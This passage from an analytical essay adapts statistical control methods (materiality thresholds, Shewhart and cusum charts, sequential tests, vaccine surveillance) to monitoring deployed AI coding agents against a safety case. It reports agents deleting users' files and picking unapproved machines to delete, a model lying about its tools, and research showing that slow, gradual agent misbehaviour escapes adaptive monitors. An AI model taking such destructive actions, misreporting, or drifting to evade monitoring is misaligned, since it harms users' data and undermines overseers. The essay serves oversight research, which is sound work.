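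So the company can be almost certain that the rate has risen. It can also be fairly certain the rise doesn't overturn the conclusion, because 156 events imply a rate of about 2.5 to 3.5 per 100,000 (a 95% confidence interval), and that whole range is below 4. The company might still want to know why its prediction was wrong by half, but the count gives it no reason to withdraw the safety case.

OpenAI drew a similar distinction for GPT-5.6. The predicted 40% rise in disallowed sexual content was statistically significant, but OpenAI judged that it did not "materially change" the model's overall risk profile. The significance test was lenient, since it would flag about one in ten categories that had not changed and did not correct for the number of categories. Even a much stricter test could have shown that the difference was real without showing whether the new rate was acceptable.

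The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose the monitors find 7 destructive actions in one week. If the rate is still 2 per 100,000 sessions, about 11% of weeks will have 7 or more, so the result is not significant at the conventional 5% level. But 7 events in 200,000 sessions also fit any rate from about 1.4 to 7.2 per 100,000, and much of that range is above the limit. If the true rate has reached 6, the agent will destroy something belonging to about 8 more users every week while the company waits to be sure. Under the reasoning in *Basic*, an improbable change can deserve attention if its consequences would be serious enough.

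Taken literally, though, "could overturn the conclusion" would make every week material. Even a week with the predicted 4 destructive actions fits rates from about 0.5 to 5.1. That range is so wide because it ignores the test results and all the earlier weeks. The company has to include that evidence when it estimates the probability that the rate has passed 4, and then decide how high that probability must be for the deviation to count as material. Substituting the observed value only shows what would follow if the deviation were real.

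### Where percentage thresholds fail

A 5% threshold would be useless for the coding agent. It would set the limit at 2.1 destructive actions per 100,000 sessions, or 4.2 a week, and 37% of weeks would have 5 or more even if nothing were wrong.

The same threshold would be far too loose for Barrett, Fox and colleagues' cyberattack safety case, which needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to reach 95% overall. If confidence in one component fell to 98%, a drop of little more than one percentage point, overall confidence would fall to about 94%, below the required level.

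A better measure is the share of the margin that a deviation uses up:

(observed − predicted) / (limit − predicted)

For the coding agent at a rate of 3, this is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 50%. In the cyberattack example, the seven components together started at about 95.2%, so the margin was 0.2 percentage points, and the drop was about six times that.

Even this measure can mislead if the company applies it to one premise at a time. Suppose the rate of destructive actions rises from 2 to 3 per 100,000 sessions, and the share that users can't recover from rises from 10% to 15%. Either change alone would bring permanent losses to 0.3 per 100,000 sessions, but both together bring them to 0.45, past the limit of 0.4. When users can't recover from 15% of destructive actions, the highest tolerable rate of those actions drops from 4 to about 2.7, even if the company's monitoring dashboard still shows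 4.

SEC staff ask companies to consider each error separately and then all of them together, including small errors that recur until their cumulative effect is material. The agent's company would miss this kind of buildup if it compared each quarter only with the one before. A 10% rise each quarter would look minor, but after eight quarters the rate would have more than doubled and passed the limit. The company should keep comparing new results with the prediction in the original case.

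Deviations can also offset each other. If the rate of destructive actions rises to 6 while better backups cut the unrecoverable share to 5%, permanent losses are 0.3 and the conclusion appears to hold. In accounting, SEC staff do not accept one error as an excuse for another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves the profit correct.

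A safety case is somewhat different, because the lower losses may be real. But the premise about the rate is false, and the conclusion now depends on backups working twice as well as the company told its reviewers. If customers went back to the old backups, losses would rise to 0.6. It seems right to reopen that premise and have someone review the new argument, even if the agent can stay in use in the meantime.

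Levitt's complaint also applies to AI. A team that knows the limit can stay below it by counting destructive actions on files, databases and cloud storage separately, with an allowance for each. SEC staff regard deliberate accounting errors as possible evidence of materiality, since managers presumably wouldn't adjust figures that no investor cared about. A developer that finds its staff relabelling borderline events should be suspicious for the same reason.

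### When the developer had warned of the harm

In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates one case to 10 July, the day after OpenAI published the model's system card. In that case, a helper agent reportedly ran a deletion command on developer Matt Shumer's personal folder, and he stopped it only after it had done considerable damage.

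OpenAI confirmed the problem in a statement by the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. Sottiaux wrote that his team had investigated "a handful" of reports. The deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access to their computers, with no sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can touch) and no automatic review of its actions. The model would try to point the system setting $HOME to a temporary folder, then mistakenly delete the folder that $HOME normally points to, which holds the user's own files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* also reports an accusation about lost production data, but Sottiaux's statement concerns only files.

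OpenAI had given some warning of this in the system card. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5 when coding, and gave unapproved deletion of cloud data as an example. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, picked three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work on one. OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent, especially on long tasks, and called the absolute rate of such behaviour low.

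OpenAI had predicted only that such things would sometimes happen, which is not enough to show that the deletions were immaterial. To compare a handful of reports with "low", one would need to know how many sessions ran with full access, how many users lost files without reporting it, and what rate OpenAI would have considered too high.

The reports also bear on premises other than the rate. OpenAI's pre-release test of destructive actions measured whether a model could finish a task without overwriting changes the testers had planted in its working environment. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, and equally well on a combined measure that also required it to finish the task. Wiping a whole personal folder during a clean-up is a different failure and can do far more damage. Supervision also looks less reassuring if a user can intervene only after files have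 started to disappear.

OpenAI's reaction suggests that it cared about more than how often the deletions happened. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called them extremely rare, but said they should not happen even in the unprotected mode and promised extra safeguards. If the acceptable rate is close to zero, a few confirmed cases are material, however small their share of sessions. A warning helps users take precautions, but it doesn't raise the amount of harm the safety case allows.

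### A numerical threshold for nuclear reactors

Some regulators have set numerical limits for decisions like these. One US rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations), covers accidents in which a nuclear reactor loses its cooling water. Operators must show by calculation that the emergency system would keep the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, from exceeding 2,200 °F.

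Operators sometimes change the calculation or find an error in it. They must then estimate the effect on the peak temperature, and what they do next depends on the size of the effect:

- Any change or error that affects the calculated temperature goes into a report at least once a year.
- If the temperature moves by more than 50 °F, the rule treats the change as significant. The operator must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.
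- If the corrected calculation no longer meets the safety criteria, the operator must propose immediate steps to show compliance or restore it.

The 50 °F threshold also covers accumulated changes, and the operator adds up their sizes regardless of direction. Suppose a plant's calculated peak is 2,100 °F, and one correction raises it by 30 °F while another lowers it by 25 °F. The new peak is only 5 °F higher, but the changes add up to 55 °F and count as significant. One good reason to count this way is that two large corrections cast doubt on the calculation even when they cancel.

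This is close to the substitution procedure, since the operator runs the model with a corrected value and compares the result with a fixed limit. However, the trigger is a change in the analysis rather than a cladding temperature measured in a real accident.

The 50 °F figure is the same regardless of a plant's margin. A plant with a calculated peak of 1,600 °F could have twelve such increases without crossing the limit, while one at 2,170 °F could cross it with an increase of 31 °F. The separate requirement for crossing the limit is therefore necessary. The coding agent's indicators likewise need one check against the forecast and another against the limit.

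Even the 2,200 °F limit has critics. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, received a petition to replace it with a limit on the share of fuel rods that rupture in an accident. The temperature limit was still in the regulations in July 2026.

### A numerical threshold for aircraft engines

For decades, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Its approval depended partly on how often the engines shut down in flight. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a risk model showed that 180-minute flights would be safe if that rate was no more than 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours (one shutdown per 50,000).

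A single engine shutdown is rarely a disaster, because the aircraft can divert on its other engine. The greater danger is that the second engine fails before the aircraft lands. A simplified calculation, which is not the FAA's own model, shows why the shutdown rate matters. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the second engine fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. The chance of needing to divert also depends on the shutdown rate, so doubling the rate makes the loss of both engines about four times as likely. Regulators can therefore control the risk of this very rare catastrophe by tracking single shutdowns, which are common enough to measure.

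Once an aircraft is in service, airlines have to watch the rate. Under the current rule in the eCFR, an airline must review its operations if its average over the past 12 months exceeds one of these values:

| Permitted distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours that trigger a review |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.03 |
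| Farther than that | 0.02 |

The airline has 30 days to report. It must look in particular for common causes, such as a maintenance error that affects both engines, which would make the risk far higher than the multiplication above gives. For 180-minute flights, the airline's trigger of 0.03 is looser than the 0.02 that the FAA expects of the world fleet. One airline flies fewer hours than the world fleet, so its average fluctuates more, which would justify the looser trigger.

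Airlines must also report every unplanned shutdown within 96 hours and investigate its cause, even when the average shutdown rate is low. The FAA can withdraw an approval altogether or order fixes for several causes that would each be tolerable alone but together push the rate too high.

### What AI would need for similar numbers

A shortage of data is not the main obstacle. The FAA wanted about 250,000 engine-hours of experience before it would evaluate an aircraft and engine. At the target rate, that experience would include only 5 shutdowns, while the invented company expects 4 destructive actions every week. With the Boeing 777, the FAA also introduced a way to approve aircraft that had no service record.

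Aviation could count engine failures reliably because a crew knows when an engine has stopped. Counting an AI agent's unauthorized file deletions is less reliable because someone has to judge whether the agent had permission, and an automated grader may not judge every model the same way.

Engines also stay the same long enough for a record to build up. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, so a 12-month average for Codex would mix the behaviour of several models. A developer could restart the count with each release, but it would then have the least data just after a change, when it most needs to know whether the rate has moved.

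The hardest thing to reproduce is the calculation that connects the measured quantity to the harm. Reactor operators have computer models of cooling, which they must either check against experiments or build with features that regulations prescribe. The FAA had its risk model. For the coding agent, it may be good enough to multiply the rate of destructive actions by the share that users cannot recover from, and a company could set a defensible limit today for a harm this easy to count. But GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, and no comparable calculation turns that rate into a probability of serious harm. A developer could still use its judgment to choose a rate at which to investigate, but it couldn't use that rate to show that the conclusion of its safety case still holds.

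## Control limits: telling a real change from chance

To decide when to investigate, quality engineers work out how much a count would vary if nothing had changed, then set a control limit that the count would rarely cross by chance. Walter Shewhart introduced charts with such limits for factory production in 1924. Applying them to a safety case is again an analogy, but the arithmetic holds for any count of rare, independent events.

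### Shewhart's limits for counts

The calculation treats each session as a separate trial with a small chance p of a destructive action. Over n sessions the average count is np, and the standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically fall from the average, is √(np(1 − p)). When p is tiny, 1 − p is practically 1, so the standard deviation is just the square root of the average. Statisticians call this pattern of counts a Poisson distribution. For an average count of λ, Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives Shewhart's limits as:

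upper limit = λ + 3√λ

lower limit = λ − 3√λ

The company expects 4 destructive actions in 200,000 sessions, so the standard deviation is 2 and the upper limit is 4 + 6 = 10. A week with 11 or more triggers an alarm. The lower limit is −2, which no count can reach.

If the rate is still 2 per 100,000, the Poisson distribution gives a 0.28% chance of 11 or more destructive actions in a week, or one false alarm every 352 weeks (nearly seven years) on average. But if the rate doubles, to the highest the safety case allows, only 18% of weeks will reach 11. The company would wait 5.4 weeks on average for an alarm, and in that time the agent would take about 22 more destructive actions than forecast.

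The week with 9 destructive actions therefore doesn't cross the three-standard-deviation limit, but it would cross a two-standard-deviation limit of 8. The table shows what the company gains and loses by moving the limit.

| Investigate at | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching a doubled rate in a given week | Average wait if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more (two standard deviations) | 47 weeks | 41% | 2.5 weeks |
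| 10 or more | 123 weeks | 28% | 3.5 weeks |
| 11 or more (three standard deviations) | 352 weeks | 18% | 5.4 weeks |
| 12 or more | 1,093 weeks | 11% | 8.9 weeks |

For one indicator, halving the wait seems worth a false alarm every 47 weeks. Three standard deviations is a convention. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, defends it partly because calculations of the cheapest limit, across many industries, usually fall between 2.5 and 3.5. He also describes a compromise in which staff start looking for a cause at a warning line of two standard deviations, but on a smaller scale and with less urgency. Under that scheme, if there were 9 destructive actions, someone would read the nine transcripts that week, without a full investigation.

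Accountants took up the same idea. Koehler (1967), in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, made up data for 1,000 performances of a factory task, some varying only by chance and others affected by causes such as faulty equipment. Every statistical rule he tried controlled costs better than the usual practice of investigating variances above 10%. The test was hypothetical, but it gives some support for basing limits on chance variation rather than a round percentage.

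Gribbin (1989), in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances*, points out that most of the accounting models assume variances follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. With small counts, that assumption would mislead the company. It implies that a value more than three standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 740 weeks, but false alarms would be twice as frequent. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a common guideline that the normal distribution is a reasonable approximation once the average count is at least 10. Below that, the exact Poisson figures are easy enough to use.

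The missing lower limit is also a problem, because a sudden fall in the count may mean that the monitors have stopped working. By Benneyan's formula, the lower limit rises above zero only when the expected count exceeds 9. The company can instead watch for consecutive weeks with no destructive actions. If nothing has changed, one such week has a 1.8% chance, but two in a row have only a 0.03% chance, so seeing two would be a good reason to check the monitors.

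More data would make the chart much better at detecting a real change. If the monitors reviewed 800,000 sessions a week, the expected count would be 16 and the limit 28, and a doubled rate would push the count above the limit in about 73% of weeks. The company could get the same effect by adding up four weeks of counts, but then it would check the chart only once a month. Daily counts would make changes harder to detect, because with an average of 0.6 a day, nearly all the points would be 0 or 1. For events this rare, Benneyan suggests plotting the number of cases between one event and the next, which here would average 50,000 sessions.

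### Page's cumulative sum

A Shewhart chart tests each week's count separately. Counts of 8, 7 and 8 in successive weeks raise no alarm, although three such weeks in a row are much less likely than one. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or "cusum", as a remedy. It carries the excess forward from week to week.

Each week, the company adds the new count to a running total and subtracts a reference value k, which lies somewhat above the expected count. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen height h. In symbols, with x for this week's count:

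new total = max(0, old total + x − k)

To choose k, the company needs the average it expects (a) and the average it most wants to detect (d). *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, gives a formula by James Lucas:

k = (d − a) / ln(d / a)

For a rise from 4 to 8 a week, k is 5.8. For a rise from 4 to 6 it is 4.9, and rounding that to 5 makes sense for a company that would like to hear of trouble before the rate reaches the limit. With h = 10, ten invented weeks might go like this:

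| Week | Destructive actions | Count minus 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | +3 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | +3 | 12 |

The total passes 10 in week 10, although no single week has crossed the two-standard-deviation limit. In the table, the total was last zero in week 4, so the rate probably rose around week 5. Weeks 5 through 10 averaged 7 destructive actions a week, which puts the new rate at roughly 3.5 per 100,000 sessions, above the forecast but still under the limit of 4.

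The chapter compares the two charts for exactly this case, an expected count of 4. The table below gives the average number of weeks until an alarm. (The figures for an average of 8 are not in the chapter, but follow from the same method.)

| True weekly average | Rate per 100,000 | Shewhart chart (11 or more) | Cusum (k = 5, h = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | 2 | 352 | 422 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 73 | 30 |
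| 6 | 3 | 23 | 9.7 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

So the cusum detects a lasting rise to 6 a week in less than half the time the Shewhart chart takes, with slightly fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is quicker for large jumps, because one extreme week is enough to trigger it. Engineers often run both. Together, the two charts would raise a false alarm at most about once every 190 weeks on average.

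After adjusting and restarting a machine, engineers may start the cusum at half of h instead of at zero, since a bad adjustment is most likely to show then. This seems well suited to AI, because a company could do the same whenever it releases a new version of the agent. Starting at 5 cuts the average time to detect a rise to 6 a week from 9.7 weeks to 6.1, but false alarms come every 398 weeks instead of every 422.

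### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Instead of using a chart, the company could pool all the data since release and test each week whether the total is significantly above the forecast. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but if the company tests every week and acts on the first significant result, each test adds another chance of one. With normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and about 32% after fifty, and a false alarm is eventually certain if the testing never ends.

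Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. Instead of asking whether the total is surprising, it compares how probable the data are under two stated rates. For the coding agent these could be the predicted rate and a doubled one. After n weeks with S destructive actions in all, the doubled rate makes the data more probable by a factor of:

ratio = 2^S × e^(−4n)

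Each destructive action doubles the ratio, and each week multiplies it by about 0.018. A week with 9 destructive actions therefore multiplies the ratio by 9.4, and a week with the expected 4 multiplies it by 0.29.

Suppose the company raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If the forecast is right, the chance of ever raising the alarm is at most one in 20, however often the company checks. This is because the weekly multiplier averages exactly 1 when nothing has changed, so the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever holding 20 dollars is at most one in 20, because a higher chance would mean the bets were better than fair. Statisticians call a test with this property "anytime-valid".

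Page's cusum is closely related to Wald's test. In Wald's test, the logarithm of the ratio changes each week by 0.69 × (count − 5.8), and 5.8 is also the k that Lucas's formula gives for a doubled rate. A cusum with that k is in effect Wald's test, restarted whenever the evidence for a change falls below its starting point. According to Bourazas, this connection is why no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects the target shift sooner than a cusum with the right k.

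Restarting matters when a change comes late. In the ten invented weeks, the ratio falls to 0.004 by week 4 because those weeks were quiet, and it climbs back only to 0.6 by week 10. If the company had started the test in week 5, the ratio would have reached 166. The cusum is faster because it discards the quiet weeks, but it produces a false alarm every few years for as long as the agent is in use. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever producing a false alarm, but is slower to detect that a good agent has become bad.

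### What vaccine surveillance adds

Vaccine safety is the best-developed precedent for this kind of monitoring. Regulators approve a vaccine based on trials that are too small to reveal rare harms, then watch for those harms as millions of people receive it. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes the main American system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links the vaccination and medical records of over nine million people. Since 2005, its researchers have compared weekly counts of chosen illnesses after a new vaccination with expected counts.

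They first used Wald's test, which requires choosing in advance how large an increase to look for. When they tested one new childhood vaccine against both a 20% increase and a doubling, they got contradictory answers. Davis explains that if the true risk is up by 20%, the data fit "20% higher" best but still fit "no change" better than "doubled". The coding agent's company would have the same problem. A rate of 2.4 per 100,000 gives 4.8 destructive actions a week, which is below 5.8, so a test against a doubled rate would keep accumulating evidence of no change.

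One of the team's statisticians, Martin Kulldorff, therefore developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares the predicted rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If S is the count so far and E is the count expected so far, the logarithm of the ratio is:

S × ln(S / E) − (S − E), when S is greater than E

With 9 destructive actions in the first week, the log-likelihood ratio is 9 × ln(2.25) − 5, or 2.3, so the best-fitting rate makes the data about ten times as probable as the forecast does. Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data always biases the comparison toward the alternative, so the threshold has to be higher than in Wald's test. The user determines the threshold by setting the total chance of a false alarm and the maximum length of surveillance.

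Other designs test the data less often and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the planned tests. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes using up this allowance in step with the share of the total information that has come in by each test.

Datalink monitoring showed that a vaccine combining measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as giving the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). After confirming the result, US health authorities recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children. The monitoring also prevented an overreaction when doctors and patients reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine. The weekly data showed no increase, and vaccination continued. A monitored rate could similarly help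 an AI company check whether a burst of complaints on social media reflects a real increase in a problem.

But the expected count can be wrong. In an early trial of the system, a newer whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the old one, contrary to earlier studies. The health plans had been getting better at recording seizures, which explained most of the apparent increase. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer. An AI company that improves its monitor halfway through the year will see a similar rise in recorded incidents.

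A review by Pfizer researchers, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, covers 18 more recent vaccine studies, 11 of which used some version of the probability ratio test. In one example, early data on the shingles vaccine Shingrix showed a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the elevated risk did not last as surveillance continued. The first people to get a new vaccine tend to be at higher risk, and the first users of a new coding agent may be just as atypical. Records also arrive late, so researchers using the Datalink have waited 12 weeks for the data to fill in. If a company's users took a month to discover missing files, its latest weeks would look better than they were.

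Vaccine researchers treat a signal as a reason to investigate further. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, which tested 15 outcomes in children every month, describes its method as rapid screening because a comparison with historical rates can't rule out other explanations. But 12 of the 18 studies in the Pfizer review reported no thorough follow-up of their signals.

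Gandhi and colleagues think the method suits vaccines because exposure is brief and any harm comes soon after. Destructive actions by a coding agent fit that description, but security flaws it leaves in someone's software do not, because they may go unnoticed for years.

### Many indicators and clustered events

If the company checks twenty indicators weekly, each with an expected count of 4 and an alarm at 11, it makes 1,040 comparisons a year and should expect about three false alarms. With the alarm set at two standard deviations above the expected count, it would get about 22. These totals are the same whether or not the indicators are related, but if the indicators tend to rise together, the false alarms will come in bunches.

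*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For each indicator, the company calculates the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if nothing has changed, then ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest. With twenty indicators and a 5% setting, it compares the smallest with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. It finds the last probability in the ranking that is below its threshold, then flags that indicator and all those ranked before it. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged indicators at or below 5%.

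A count of 11 would no longer be enough on its own, since its probability of 0.28% is just over the 0.25% threshold. The company would need 12, and its chance of catching a doubled rate in a given week would drop from 18% to 11%. That is too much sensitivity to deleted databases to lose because someone added a dozen indicators of tone and formatting. A company could reasonably keep its few most serious indicators out of the pool and accept some extra false alarms from them.

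The same paper warns against deciding by rules of thumb. Many teams use the population stability index to measure how far the mix of a model's inputs or outputs has moved, and treat 0.10 and 0.25 as the points where concern should begin. The paper accepts those values only as labels, because the index value that chance alone can produce depends on the amount of data. It also recommends that teams record the size of a change with a confidence interval, as well as whether the change was statistically significant.

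Clustering is a more serious problem, because Poisson limits assume that events are independent, as SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* notes. An AI agent's actions can easily violate this assumption. One customer may run the same faulty script every night, or a popular prompt template may lead hundreds of users into the same mistake. If destructive actions always came in threes, the average could still be 4 a week, but any week with at least four clusters would have 11 or more. The chance of that is 4.6%, so false alarms would come every 21 or 22 weeks on average instead of every 352.

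The company could count affected users or separate incidents instead of individual actions. It could also measure how much the count varied over a stable period and widen the limits to match. Either way, it will detect changes more slowly, since twelve deletions by one script carry much less information than twelve unrelated ones. It still needs the full count for the safety case, which depends on how much data people lost.

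### When usage drifts

Growth in traffic is easy to handle. If sessions double to 400,000 a week, the expected count becomes 8 and the upper limit 16.5. A chart of the rate can use limits that vary with the number of sessions. Changes in the work people use the agent for are harder to handle. On a chart that allows only for chance, some of the week-to-week movement that OpenAI saw within single deployments will look like a change in the agent.

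A model's output can change without the model becoming worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a team can detect a shift in a model's predictions without knowing the right answers, but can't conclude from that shift that the model is performing less well.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that aims to separate harmless drift from harmful change. It scores how unusual each new case is, for example by how far the model's prediction was from the true outcome, and ranks that score among those of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor keeps a running total that tends to grow when some ranks come up more often than others, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 100 times its starting value, which happens by chance in at most 1% of deployments. When only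 the mix of inputs has shifted, and only mildly, the monitor reweights the earlier cases to resemble the new ones so that the shift doesn't trigger an alarm.

On three datasets, the method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect a harmful change, while an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee took 537, 603 and 803. When Prinster and colleagues used a weaker guarantee, an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms, the delays fell a little, to 102, 156 and 143. In a test with images, their monitor raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness that set off the standard version, but it did raise one at the most severe level. However, these tests used small neural networks predicting things like medical spending, where the right answer becomes known for every case, which isn't true of a coding agent because nobody labels every session.

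*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) studies a setting closer to current AI products, monitoring language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its monitor is anytime-valid and compares the system's miss rate with an allowance of 10%. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries in every run with a harmful change, and raised none in the runs without a harmful change. It detected changes about as often as a cusum that was given the new miss rate in advance, except when that rate was close to the allowance.

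The paper also reports that after a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate rose to 16.4% if the system still relied on the old model's scores, but stayed at 9.9% if the researchers recalibrated it on fresh data. A company that updates its agent should likewise be slow to assume that the old limits still apply.

A monitor that keeps adjusting to new behaviour can raise fewer false alarms, but it has a weakness of its own. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that learned by asking one another questions, some of whose answers changed over time. They summarised the group's behaviour as a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart. With limits fixed early on, the chart raised repeated alarms even though the agents were only keeping up with the changing answers. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps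 removed most of those alarms.

The researchers then had one agent turn bad, replacing a growing share of its answers, up to 75%, with a planted phrase. The adaptive chart clearly detected the change when it happened over 10 steps. When it was spread over 800 steps, the limits shifted along with the behaviour and the chart mostly failed to detect the change, while the other agents' accuracy fell further than it had after the sudden attack. Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough change can escape detection by any adaptive limits of this kind, and conjecture that every monitor faces some version of the trade-off. Their repeated trials used a simple stand-in for the language model, so the exact detection rates may not apply to real agents.

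For a safety case, the fixed baseline seems the better choice, even with the extra alarms. The case rests on a prediction about a particular kind of use. If the rate has risen because customers have moved to other work, the original argument didn't cover that change, and an alarm about it isn't really false. The company could also run an adaptive chart to catch sudden jumps, as long as nobody treats its moving average as the new forecast.

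### When normal behaviour was never safe

A control chart can show that a process is stable without showing that its results are acceptable. Benneyan gives the example of a hospital where half of all medications cause an adverse event, month after month, so the process is in control but unacceptable. He also warns that an improvement counts as out of control, since the term means only that the underlying behaviour has shifted.

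The objection holds whenever a company sets its limits from past data. If the coding agent had been destroying files at a rate of 5 per 100,000 since release, the average would be 10 a week and the upper limit 19. A week with 15 destructive actions would fall within the limit, although the safety case had failed from the first day. Setting limits this way also takes a long time. Benneyan recommends at least 25 to 35 periods of data before concluding that a process is in control. For weekly counts, that means six to eight months, which is longer than the four months OpenAI took to replace GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6.

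However, Shewhart's formula doesn't require past data. The limit of 10 for the coding agent came from the forecast in the safety case, so an agent that had always run at 5 per 100,000 would cross it in about 42% of weeks. Setting the limit from a forecast only works if the forecast rate was acceptable. Nobody has worked out a tolerable rate for lying about tools, so a chart could show that the model had started to lie more often, but not whether it had always lied too often.

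Where a tolerable rate exists, the company can also reverse the test. With an ordinary control chart, it assumes that the agent is behaving as predicted until the data show otherwise. It could instead assume that the rate is at the limit of 4 per 100,000 until the data show that it is lower. At that rate, two weeks would produce 9 or fewer destructive actions only about 4% of the time, so a two-week total that low is fairly strong evidence that the agent is under the limit. An agent running at the forecast rate would pass 72% of the time. Repeating the test every two weeks until the agent passes would make an agent at the limit more likely to pass by chance, just as repeated looks make false alarms more likely, so the company would need a sequential version of this test too.

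## Weighing the cost of an investigation against the cost of a missed change

A control limit of 11 doesn't depend on how long an investigation takes, or on whether a missed change means that users lose some scratch files or a hospital loses its records. In the 1960s accountants began to weigh the cost of investigating against the cost of missing a change when deciding whether to investigate. Applying their models to the coding agent is again reasoning by analogy.

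### Comparing two costs

Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke published the first of these models in 1961. It uses three quantities:

- q is the probability that something has really changed.
- C is the cost of an investigation.
- L is the loss that the company would avoid by finding and correcting the change.

A manager who investigates pays C, whatever turns up. A manager who doesn't investigate has a probability q of losing L, so the expected loss is q × L. The investigation is therefore worth its cost when

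q × L > C, or q > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the critical probability. If a missed change costs five times as much as an investigation, the critical probability is 20%. (The three accountants worked with the probability that nothing had changed, so their version of the threshold is (L − C) / L.)

Koehler gives an example from Bierman in which a company budgets $10,000 a year for an expense and spends $13,000. An investigation costs $40. If the overspending has a real cause, Bierman assumes it would continue for four years, at a present cost of about $9,000. The critical probability is 40 / 9,000, or about 0.4%, so the manager should investigate on the slightest suspicion.

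Bierman estimated the probability that the overspending was only chance by calculating how often chance alone would produce an overspend at least this large, given that there was an overspend, and got 62%. Koehler points out that this is not the probability the model needs. He credits the objection to Leo McMenimen, who imagined a company where nothing ever goes wrong. Every overspend there is due to chance, but Bierman's method would still give a large one a low probability of being due to chance.

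If the coding agent's rate of destructive actions hasn't changed, 2.1% of weeks will still have 9 or more. The probability that a week with 9 reflects a real change also depends on how often real changes happen, which the control limit doesn't take into account. It is easy to make the same mistake here and conclude from the 2.1% that this probability is 97.9%.

### Allowing for the size of the change

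Duvall's *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* (1967) objected that quality-control procedures take no explicit account of what an investigation costs or achieves. His own rule also drops the idea that a process is either fine or broken. Largay (1978), in *The Investigation of Cost Variances Modeled as a Partially Observable Markov Process*, describes how it works. Duvall treats each variance x as the sum of a random part and a part y that management could control. If y averages zero over time, the best estimate of it is

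estimated y = ρ² × x,

where ρ² is the square of y's standard deviation divided by the square of x's. In other words, it is the share of the past variation that came from controllable causes.

A count of 9 is 5 above the coding agent's forecast. If 30% of the past variation came from real changes, the estimated real excess is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 a week. Bierman's example had no such correction and treated the whole $3,000 as real overspend, although Koehler notes that the true average could just as well have been $11,000, with the rest due to chance.

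Duvall then multiplies y by k, the present value of the future cost of each uncorrected dollar, and subtracts C. He averages the result over the plausible values of y, and the manager investigates if the average is positive. The rule also covers favourable variances, since a manager who learns why costs fell may be able to keep them low.

### Adding what the company already believed

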